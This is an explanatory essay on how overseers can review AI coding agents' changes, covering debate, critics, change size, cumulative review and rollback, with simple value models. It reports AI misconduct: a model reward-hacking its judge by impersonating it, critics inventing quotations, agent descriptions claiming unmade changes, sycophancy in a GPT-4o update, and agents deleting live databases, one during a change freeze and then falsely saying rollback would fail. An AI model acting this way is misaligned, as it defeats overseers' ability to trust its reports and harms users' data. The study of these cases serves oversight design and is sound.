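A critic can sometimes argue about software in this way. For example, the critic could show the reviewer a short sequence in which the bank takes the money, the reply is lost and the loop sends the request again. The reviewer can follow those steps without understanding the rest of the module.

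Other assumptions are harder to meet. The critic has to find the flaw, but a long argument may contain one that neither side can locate. The judge has to check the disputed step correctly. Some disputes, such as whether a refactor makes code easier to maintain, don't depend on a single step.

### How much a convincing justification is worth

Suppose that the payment company's agent can convincingly justify 90% of its good changes. What this tells the overseer depends on b, the share of harmful changes that also get a convincing justification. By Bayes' rule,

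Harmful share of justified changes = h·b / [h·b + (1 − h) × 0.9]

Suppose 5% of changes are harmful, and reviewers approve 60% of the harmful changes (b = 0.6) and 90% of the harmless ones. Then 3.4% of approved changes are harmful (0.03/0.885). If a check cuts b to 0.1 and reviewers still approve 90% of harmless changes, that share falls to 0.6% (0.005/0.86).

Now suppose that the company merges only changes that pass the usual review and also have a convincing justification. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, the value per proposal is

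0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.6 × b × 40 − 0.1 = 0.71225 − 1.2b

| Requirement | Harmful changes that convince (b) | Harmful share of justified changes | Value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | – | – | −0.398 |
| Review and a persuasive account | 60% | 3.4% | −0.008 |
| Review and a checked justification | 10% | 0.6% | 0.592 |

These values leave out the cost of obtaining and checking the justification. The company could spend up to 0.59 more per proposal on a check, nearly six times the cost of the original review, before losing money.

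Even the persuasive account brings the company close to breaking even, but this depends heavily on the assumption that harmful changes the reviewer misses are no more likely than other harmful changes to come with a convincing account. An agent that never thought of lost replies will write a sincere and convincing account of the retry loop, and a reviewer who hasn't thought of them either will believe it. If every harmful change the reviewer misses comes with a convincing account, the requirement prevents no additional harm and blocks a tenth of the good changes, so the value falls to about −0.49, worse than review alone. The result of a test that simulates failures is more likely to be independent of the reviewer's mistakes, because it doesn't depend on what the reviewer finds plausible.

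### Debate against one-sided advice

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. An ordinary pull request resembles consultancy because the agent that wrote the change also writes the case for it.

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, and debate helped weaker judges. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested tasks without hidden information, where debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. This suggests that some of the gain in the first study came from debaters passing on evidence the judge lacked. A code reviewer can already see the whole diff, so the result from tasks without hidden information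 is more relevant to code review.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) finds that debate raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while one-sided advice lowered it by 1.3 points. But in many such comparisons, the lone adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people could instead consult a frontier model that was free to argue for the answer it judged correct, and none of the oversight methods tested did better than this.

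*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With one-sided advice, in which the adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

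Debate corrected many mistakes, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above chance. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, however, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of judgements were that confident, so an overseer who acted only on those would need another way to settle most cases.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no beliefs in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. A company that uses an AI reviewer would need to test debate with that particular model before relying on it.

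### AI critics of code

Criticism may be the most useful part of a debate for a reviewer who can see the whole change. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

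The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer incorrect solutions, a drop of 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. It rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling whether the work was correct, and the judge checked less of the work when it could rely on the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it can see more than the judge and the judge verifies the critic's claims. This conclusion rests on five pairings, so it is more a promising hypothesis than an established rule.

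A single independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit of the full debate, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If a critic cut the payment reviewer's miss rate by the same 7.3 to 10 points, the value per proposal would rise by 0.15 to 0.20, before subtracting the resources the critique uses. That is four or five times as much as editing added for the same reviewer.

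But the judges here were models, and human reviewers might use the criticism differently. In earlier work by Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues, AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and model-written code, but some of the problems they reported weren't real. A false report can make a reviewer reject a good change, so a critic should also supply evidence the reviewer can check, such as an input that makes the code fail.

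### What training does to justifications

An agent that learns from approvals may learn to win them without doing better work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to exploit the judge, for example by adding comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions did this.

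The researchers then added a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

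Another approach is to train a model to write explanations that a weaker system can check. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes both honest and deliberately misleading solutions, while a weaker model learns to tell them apart. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that this training made the first model less accurate. It solved 60% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a difference they called the "legibility tax".

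In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) used one model to solve a problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while Kim and Lee's version of the original prover-verifier game reached 22.3%. They used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

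The rewritten solution must keep the original answer but need not follow the reasoning that produced it. This is acceptable if the reviewer can verify the new argument step by step, but it becomes a problem if they treat the explanation as a record of why the agent made the change.

### Explanations and over-reliance

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice, whether or not the advice was right. People relied on the advice less when they had to work on the task before seeing it, though this took more effort. A reviewer could similarly list possible failures before reading the agent's description of a change.

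*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a review by Fok and Weld, which concludes that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. It also cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with the task when checking was easier or the stakes were higher.

In code review, it is hard to tell understanding from persuasion. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real code changes with an AI's advice (*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, 2026).

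| What the AI provided | Average trust (out of 5) | Decisions that matched its advice |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| A recommendation with reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| The same, with detailed explanations in the code | 3.99 | 77.5% |

The AI's recommendation always matched the project's decision, so more agreement also meant more correct decisions by that standard. But the experiment didn't test how such reasons would affect participants when the advice was bad. The reasons might have helped them spot the error, or made the bad advice more convincing.

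The detailed explanations earned the most trust but not the most agreement. The drop in agreement from 89.2% to 77.5% could be due to chance, and a software error paired some changes more often with some kinds of advice. Still, every written comment that questioned the AI's reasoning came from participants who saw the detailed version. Detail gives people something specific to dispute. Plans do too, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands.

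### Descriptions that don't match the code

Most agents already write a pull request description without being asked, which is one kind of justification. The description may be the only record of why a change exists. In comments analysed by Agarwal and colleagues, developers complained that AI-written code looks polished even when it is wrong, and that they often can't recover the reasoning behind it.

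*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. It scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the project files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. By this measure, 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, had a serious mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

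They also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes. Omissions may be more dangerous, because a reviewer who trusts the description won't know to look for the missing changes.

Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the rest. This could mean reviewers notice misleading descriptions, but some of the mismatches were probably unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and placeholder phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Projects still merged 115 of the mismatched pull requests, about one in 160 of all those merged.

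The score is also rough. On a human-labelled sample, it found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the changes it flagged were false alarms. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It uses language models to measure how closely text and code are related, and finds that agents' descriptions match their diffs slightly better than human ones do.

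Neither method would catch the false claim about the retry loop, because a description that says the loop "handles bank timeouts safely" mentions the right files and uses the right words. Reviewers can use automated comparison to check whether the agent changed the code it says it changed, but they need a test to check claims about how the code behaves.

### How persuasive an unchecked account can be

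Outside software development, AI systems are better than expert humans at changing people's minds through text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. AI systems moved people's views on UK policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had researched the topics and four of them were world champions. In a test with real money, an AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

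The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the other side had lied or made things up.

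Unlike code reviewers, the participants in these conversations had no test to run, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. A coding agent usually has no such instructions, but the mathematics experiment shows how training on approvals can also push a model toward persuasion.

Long explanations were a problem in both settings, so reviewers have a reason to limit how much an agent can write in its own defence. The limit need not apply to tests or formal proofs, because a computer can check those at any length. A checkable justification also leaves less to the reviewer's judgement. Suppose fluent explanations made the payment reviewer more trusting, raising the miss rate from 0.6 to 0.9. If an agent can write a persuasive account for 60% of harmful changes, the value per proposal would fall from −0.008 to −0.37, almost as low as with no justification. If the agent must instead pass a check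 that only 10% of harmful changes pass, the value would fall from 0.59 to 0.53.

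## Does demanding smaller changes make review better?

An overseer can limit the size of a change as well as how much the agent writes to defend it. The payment company's agent put a retry loop, some cleanup and a few tests into one pull request. The reviewer could have refused to review it until the agent sent the parts separately.

Reviewers have some reason to ask agents for smaller changes. *Agentic Much?* (2026) compared the commits of GitHub developers who use coding agents and found that AI-assisted commits tend to add more lines, in more files, than human-written ones. The difference appears mainly among the larger commits. A quarter of all AI-assisted commits added 114 lines or more.

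### Attention per line

Suppose the reviewer spends 20 minutes on a 400-line diff, or three seconds per line. A simple model from search theory, the mathematics of looking for things like lost ships, relates this attention to the miss rate:

m = e^(−k·t/n)

Here n is the number of lines, t is the total review time, and k measures how much the reviewer gets out of each second spent on a line. The payment reviewer's miss rate of 0.6 corresponds to a k of about 0.17.

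Now the agent splits the change into five parts of 80 lines, and the reviewer spends 20 minutes on each. That allows 15 seconds per line, and the miss rate falls to about 0.08. In this model, the improvement comes from the reviewer spending 100 minutes instead of 20, and 100 minutes on the original diff would have had the same effect. If the reviewer spends only 20 minutes in total, four on each part, every line still gets three seconds and the miss rate is still 0.6.

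A fair test of splitting therefore has to hold total review time fixed. Splitting then helps only if it raises k. It might, because a reviewer can keep all of an 80-line change in mind, and a line that doesn't belong is easier to notice in a change with a single purpose. But the reviewer also needs time to read each part's description and recall the surrounding code. If that takes two minutes per part, five parts use up 10 of the 20 minutes before any close reading starts.

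Suppose that, on balance, smaller changes cut the miss rate from 0.6 to 0.3 and raise the cost of review from 0.1 to 0.15. The value per proposal is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.3 × 40 − 0.15 = 0.9025 − 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.1525

That is 0.55 better than the original −0.3975, and it turns the company's loss into a gain. But some of the improvement comes from the reviewer spending more time, 50% more if cost is proportional to time. Spending the same extra time on the unsplit change would cut the miss rate to about 0.46 and raise the value to −0.18, so time accounts for about 0.22 of the improvement and splitting for the other 0.33.

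The company could also leave the change whole and review it for about 2.4 times as long. This would bring the miss rate down to 0.3 at a cost of 0.24, for a value of about 0.07. Splitting the change still has a higher value, but by much less than the comparison with the original review suggests. The model also assumes that the last minute of a long review is as useful as the first, and that a long enough review finds every fault. But a reviewer who has never thought about lost replies might not notice that the payment label is missing, however long they study the retry loop.

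### Separate verdicts

Splitting a pull request can help even an overseer who judges every change correctly. Suppose the tidying-up is worth 3 to the payment company, and the agent has combined it with a new logging scheme worth −2. Together they are worth 1, so the overseer approves the pull request. If they arrive separately, the overseer approves the tidying-up, rejects the logging scheme and gets the full 3. If the logging scheme were worth −4, the overseer would reject the combined change and lose the tidying-up.

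Demanding smaller changes gives an overseer that can only approve or reject some of the power to edit. It can reject the parts it doesn't want, although it still can't write better ones. This only works if the parts make sense on their own. For example, an overseer can't usefully approve a loop and reject the function that the loop calls.

Small changes also make faults easier to trace. Suppose 64 changes have gone live since the service last worked properly. An engineer can test the version halfway through the series, see which half introduced the fault, and repeat this on that half. After six tests, the engineer knows which change is responsible but still has to find the fault inside it, which is much quicker in 40 lines than in 4,000.

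### Faults that no single part contains

Suppose the payment agent does remember the label and sends its fix in two parts. The first part changes the function that sends a payment request so it creates a new label each time it runs. So far the function runs once for each payment, so every payment gets one label and the change is correct. The second part puts a loop around the function. The reviewer remembers to ask about lost replies, confirms that the service labels its payments, and approves.

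The service can still charge customers twice. Each pass through the loop calls the function again and creates a new label, so the bank treats the repeat as a new payment. Neither diff contains a line that was wrong when the reviewer saw it. The reviewer would have had a better chance of noticing the problem if both parts had been on the screen together.

Five parts form ten pairs, any of which can conflict, and a reviewer who sees one part at a time has to remember the others or look them up. Some reviewers look beyond the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated method missed about four in ten such references in a validation sample. Most of these comments told the contributor to look at, reuse or follow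 the existing code. Reviewers may well check other files without mentioning them, but few comments show the kind of checking that would catch the label fault.

### Small steps that add up

A series of changes can also do harm even when no two of them conflict. Suppose a reviewer accepts any useful change that makes payments up to 1% slower, because 1% seems too small to argue about. After 50 such changes, payments could take 64% longer, which the reviewer would never have approved as a single change.

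If an overseer scores every step correctly and approves only improvements, a series of approved changes can't add up to a loss. A loss requires the overseer's verdict on some change to differ from its true value. Here they differ because the reviewer tolerates small losses. A flawed test can also make them differ, as when two updates each raised the measured score while lowering the true one.

Dividing the work between reviewers can have the same effect. Suppose one reviewer cares only about speed and approves a change that raises speed by 1 point but lowers reliability by 2. Another cares only about reliability and approves a change that raises reliability by 1 point but lowers speed by 2. Each approved an improvement by their own standard, but together the changes leave the service a point worse on both.

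### Reviewing the accumulated difference

An overseer can address this by reviewing the accumulated change as well as each step. The overseer keeps a fixed baseline, such as the last version someone reviewed as a whole, and periodically compares the current version with it. This takes no special preparation, because version-control software can show the diff between any two stored versions. In the label example, the accumulated diff shows the loop and the line that creates the label together.

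Limits can likewise apply to the total. Instead of accepting a 1% slowdown per change, the company could require that payments never become more than 5% slower than at the baseline, however many changes it merges. The baseline has to stay fixed between these reviews, because if it moved forward with every approval, the allowance would start again each time.

An accumulated diff can be long, which brings back the problem that splitting was meant to solve. But it is often shorter than its parts combined, because it leaves out any line that one change adds and a later one removes. Someone has also already read the individual lines, so the reviewer can concentrate on how the changes interact and what they add up to, such as how many requests a single payment can trigger or which customer data the service can now read.

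Reviewing the accumulated changes also requires a better measure than the original gate used. If a time limit in the gate's tests hides a loss, rerunning those tests on the first and last versions will hide it too.

Suppose the company does an accumulated review after every ten proposals and spends 0.5 on it, five times the cost of an ordinary review. This adds 0.05 to the cost of each proposal and would reduce the value from 0.1525 to 0.1025 if the extra review found nothing. Since a harmful change causes a loss of 40, the extra review recovers its cost if it prevents one such loss every 80 times it is done. A team can make this review routine by merging the small parts into a separate branch and reviewing that branch as a whole before it joins the main version.

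### What reviewers find in small and large changes

The best-known evidence for small changes comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. It collected data on 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which 50 developers examined 3.2 million lines of code over the ten months to May 2006. SmartBear's summary in CM Crossroads reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. It recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, at under 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes.

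Nobody assigned the sizes at random, and SmartBear explains the decline by saying that reviewers won't spend weeks on a very large change, which means they gave each line less time. Defects found per hour is therefore the most useful figure for a fair comparison. According to the summary, reviewers found about 15 per hour, and more only for changes of fewer than 150 lines. If that is right, splitting a 1,200-line change into three 400-line parts would not help reviewers find more defects for the same effort, but splitting it into 100-line parts might.

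Defects found per line is also an ambiguous measure of review quality, because large changes may contain fewer faults per line. A developer who renames a function everywhere can change a thousand lines with little risk. SmartBear faced the same ambiguity in the roughly 15% of reviews where the author had annotated the change beforehand. Reviewers found almost no defects in these, which could mean that the authors had already corrected their mistakes or that the notes had made reviewers less careful. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had corrected their mistakes. The summary describes no similar check for large changes, where it attributes a low defect count to poor review.

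A larger and more recent study is also hard to interpret. The online guide *Modern Code Review* cites work by Mariotto and colleagues on 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects, in which 66% to 75% of the defects found were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That share depends on how many pull requests were that size and how many defects they contained. It doesn't measure how likely a reviewer is to catch a given defect, so it can't by itself justify a 400-line limit.

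Farrag cites a result from Microsoft that relies less on counting defects. Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful review comments was smaller for changes that touched more files. This suggests that reviewers have more trouble understanding changes spread across many files, whatever the total number of lines.

Google's public guidelines for engineers describe 100 lines as usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 as usually too large, and they allow a reviewer to reject a change for its size alone. In a study of the company's own reviews, Sadowski and colleagues (2018) reported a median change size of 24 lines. Google's experience shows that a very large organisation can work this way, but not how many faults its reviewers would miss if the changes were bigger, because Google also has quick reviews, extensive automated tests and purpose-built tools.

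None of these studies ran a direct test, which would plant known faults in a set of changes, split a randomly chosen half of them into smaller parts, and give the reviewers of each half the same total time.

### Size and merging

Research on agents' pull requests mostly measures whether projects merge them. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents and found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger. The difference is modest, since an unmerged pull request picked at random would have more changed lines than a random merged one about 58% of the time.

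The maintainers' comments in the study show that they don't all want the same thing. One closed a pull request with the words "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Another closed one because a different pull request had combined all the related changes.

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, analysed the same 33,596 pull requests and found that larger ones were less likely to be merged, even after accounting for which agent wrote them and whether anyone reviewed them. Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *The Dose Makes the Agent*, studied how the size of agents' changes relates to merging and to friction in review. According to Farrag, they found a negative relation for every agent.

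Reviewers' limited attention is only one possible reason for this pattern. Larger changes also have more opportunities to fail automated checks, and in the data from Ehsani and colleagues, failed checks separated merged from unmerged pull requests more clearly than size did. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, sorted 306 rejected bug fixes by the reason for rejection. Fixes with technical problems, nearly always a failed build or test, had the highest median size, at 293 changed lines, compared with 103 for fixes that developers rejected for a faulty implementation.

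*AgenticFlict* (2026) finds that merge conflicts, in which two changes alter the same code in incompatible ways, become more common as agents' pull requests get bigger. Smaller changes would probably reduce these conflicts, which would be a benefit even if reviewers caught no more faults.

The evidence that smaller changes merge faster is mixed. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) found no link between a pull request's size and its time to merge in about 845,000 pull requests from popular projects. Time to merge also depends on queues and priorities, so small changes could still take less work to review. Pansuriya and colleagues found that the number of changed lines and files is more closely related to the work of reviewing a change than to whether the project accepts it.

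None of this shows that small changes are more often correct. The main danger of a large diff is that the reviewer misses a fault and approves it, and these studies count a merged pull request as a success even if it has a hidden fault. Rejection doesn't reliably indicate a faulty change either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* could attribute only 35.7% of a sample of 353 rejected pull requests to a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had causes such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation.

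Many merges also happen too quickly for the reviewer's attention to matter. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of creation. Some developers will have read the code beforehand, but a size limit can't improve the review of a change that nobody reads.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* recommends giving agents smaller tasks but does not test whether this helps. Asking for smaller changes at the start still seems more practical than sending back a finished change, because the agent can then plan parts that work independently.

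InfoQ (2026) quotes engineers at Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software, as saying that "the size of the diff stopped being the useful signal." They look instead at the blast radius, meaning how much damage a fault could do, and do their main checking while they gradually release a feature to customers. This is one company's opinion, but the payment case supports looking at the blast radius, since a three-line loop that handles every payment deserves more scrutiny than a thousand lines of renamed variables.

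### DORA's 2025 survey

A team can work in small steps without measuring individual diffs, and surveys of whole teams may show benefits that studies of pull requests miss. The largest recent survey of this kind is the 2025 *State of AI-assisted Software Development* by DORA, a part of Google Cloud, which sells AI tools to developers. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025 and also drew on more than 100 hours of qualitative data.

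DORA measured AI adoption by combining three answers: how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve a problem. It measured instability, also from respondents' answers, by combining the share of deployments that needed immediate repair with the share that were unplanned responses to an incident. The analysis compared people who were similar in their personal characteristics, environment and working methods but differed in AI adoption.

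People with higher AI adoption reported that their teams delivered more changes, but that delivery was less stable. In 2024, DORA had found that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and an estimated 7.2% rise in instability, so the throughput finding reversed while the instability finding did not.

DORA looked for signs that AI adoption makes unstable delivery less harmful and found none. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout, which weakens the case for accepting more failures in exchange for faster fixes.

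DORA also looked for practices that change the outcomes associated with AI adoption. When teams worked in small batches, AI adoption was associated with a larger gain in product performance and less friction at work, but a slightly smaller gain in how effective individuals felt, possibly because part of AI's appeal is producing a lot of code at once. When people often used version control to roll back changes, AI adoption was associated with a larger gain in team performance.

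These results support small batches only indirectly, because the outcomes that improved were people's ratings of their products, teams and working conditions, not the share of faults that reviewers catch. The survey is also a snapshot, so the link may exist because well-run teams both work in small batches and get more out of AI. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, which is more directly relevant but has the same weakness.

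The survey also provides little evidence about agents that work alone. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, and most of their experience was with chatbots and code completion. Someone who accepts a few suggested lines at a time is already reviewing small changes, but someone who receives a finished feature from an agent has to decide how to divide it for review.

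## When can a change be undone, and what is that worth?

Some faults get past review even when the diff is small. If the payment company merges the retry loop and later discovers the double charges, it can roll back to the version without the loop. Unlike editing, rolling back can reduce the harm from faults the reviewer missed.

### Restoring and repairing

Rollback takes four steps:

1. Before the change goes live, the company keeps the old version in a form it can run again. Version control does this for code, but databases and model weights need copies of their own.
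2. Once the change is live, someone notices the harm and traces it to the change. A customer might complain, or an automated monitor might count pairs of identical charges.
3. An engineer restores the old version, which stops the double charging.
4. The company repairs what the change did in the meantime. It works out who paid twice, refunds them and corrects the shops' accounts.

The third step may take only minutes, but it doesn't return any money. The fourth can take weeks if the records don't show which charges were mistakes.

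Let d be the chance that the company notices the harm, and r the share of the damage it then avoids or repairs. The average loss from an approved harmful change falls from L to

L(1 − d·r)

With d = 0.7 and r = 0.9, the loss falls from 40 to 14.8. The value per proposal becomes

0.9025 − 0.05 × 0.6 × 14.8 − 0.1 = 0.9025 − 0.444 − 0.1 = 0.3585

That is an improvement of about 0.76 over the original −0.3975, 20 times what editing gained for the same reviewer. The company would break even if d·r were only about 0.33.

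Speed matters because r depends on how much harm has already happened. Let s be the share of the total harm that occurs before the company restores the old version, and q the share of it that the company can repair. Then

r = 1 − s(1 − q)

If a fifth of the harm has happened and refunds make up for half of it, r is 0.9. If the company notices late, four fifths of the harm has happened, and refunds still make up for half, then r drops to 0.6 and the value per proposal falls to about 0.11.

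A company that readily rolls back changes will sometimes undo a good one by mistake. If it did this to 5% of the good changes it approved, it would lose at most 0.045 per proposal, so in this example it makes sense to roll back on fairly weak evidence. The calculation leaves out the cost of backups and monitoring. It also overstates the value of rollback if the most harmful faults are the hardest to notice or repair.

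### Keeping the choice open

Economists have a more general account of why it is valuable to be able to reverse a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much it would be worth preserved. They showed that if development is irreversible and better information will arrive later, a planner should count its expected benefits as lower than they first appear, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. The difference is the value of keeping the choice open, called option value.

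Suppose an agent proposes to delete a table of old payment records that nothing seems to use. Deleting it would save 10 units in storage costs, but there is a 20% chance that a monthly report needs the table, and losing it would then cost 45 units. Deleting it now is worth 10 − 0.2 × 45 = 1 unit on average, so an overseer who looked only at the average would approve.

The company could instead block access to the table for a month and delete it only if the report still runs. The delay cuts the saving to 9, which the company gets 80% of the time, so this plan is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 6.2. But if no report were due that month, the company would learn nothing and the delay would cost it 1. The ability to undo a change is worth little if nobody will find out whether the change did harm.

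### What the company can and can't take back

Changes differ in how much a company can restore and in what remains afterwards.

| Change | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| New code | Deploy the old version | Whatever the new code did while it ran |
| Updated model | Put the old weights back | Answers and decisions the new model already gave |
| Deleted data | Restore a separate backup, if there is one | A gap for everything since the backup |
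| Payment | Send a refund | Fees, and any bills the customer couldn't pay meanwhile |
| Sent message | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first message |
| Leaked password | Replace it | Anything someone copied while it worked |
| Leaked customer data | Nothing brings it back | Copies outside the company's reach |

A deletion does all its damage at once, so s is 1 and r depends entirely on the backup. A leak also does its damage at once, but almost none of it can be repaired, so r is close to zero. For changes like a leak, rollback adds almost nothing to the gate.

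*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of agents' actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. A second action can offset a compensatable action, such as a payment, but not erase it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between rolling back the agent's own stored state, a half-finished task, and an effect on the outside world. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any kind of rollback, and rollback of outside effects is the rarest.

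### A model update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. People designed the update, but the steps for rolling back an AI-designed one are the same. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

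OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and watched how people used it, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a quick partial fix, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The hard part was noticing the harm. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. It now thinks several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. The rollback restored the old model but couldn't undo the answers users had already received.

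### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using, despite a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that rollback wouldn't work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data, writing in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". An overseer who believed the agent would have lost data that could be recovered.

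Replit's chief executive then announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and better rollback. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how to roll a development database back to a checkpoint and how to restore a live database to an earlier point in time.

A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer, PocketOS, and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old.

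Restoring that backup left the database without the customers who had joined since it was made, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected reconciling the two sets of records to take weeks.

Tom's Hardware reports that Railway, the host, later recovered the deleted data, apparently in full. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains why an undo feature had not helped. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had used the API, the interface for programs, where deletions took effect immediately.

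Railway already knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, an employee explained it to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Since the PocketOS case, deletions through the API also wait 48 hours. The delay has very little downside and gives a company the option to recover deleted data, provided someone notices within two days that it is missing.

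### When other changes depend on it

Rollback gets harder as time passes, even if the company has kept a copy of the old version. Suppose a week after the retry loop goes live, another agent uses it to send refunds and a third adds a report on how many retries each bank needs. Removing the loop would then break both refunds and the report. Restoring the whole service to last week's version would also remove every good change made since.

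If each later change has a 3% chance of depending on the loop, the chance that an engineer can remove the loop cleanly after n later changes is 0.97ⁿ, or about 54% after 20 changes and 22% after 50. Agents produce changes faster, which shortens the time in which a clean removal is possible. If the company triples its output but takes just as long to notice a fault, 20 later changes become 60 and the chance of a clean removal drops to about 16%.

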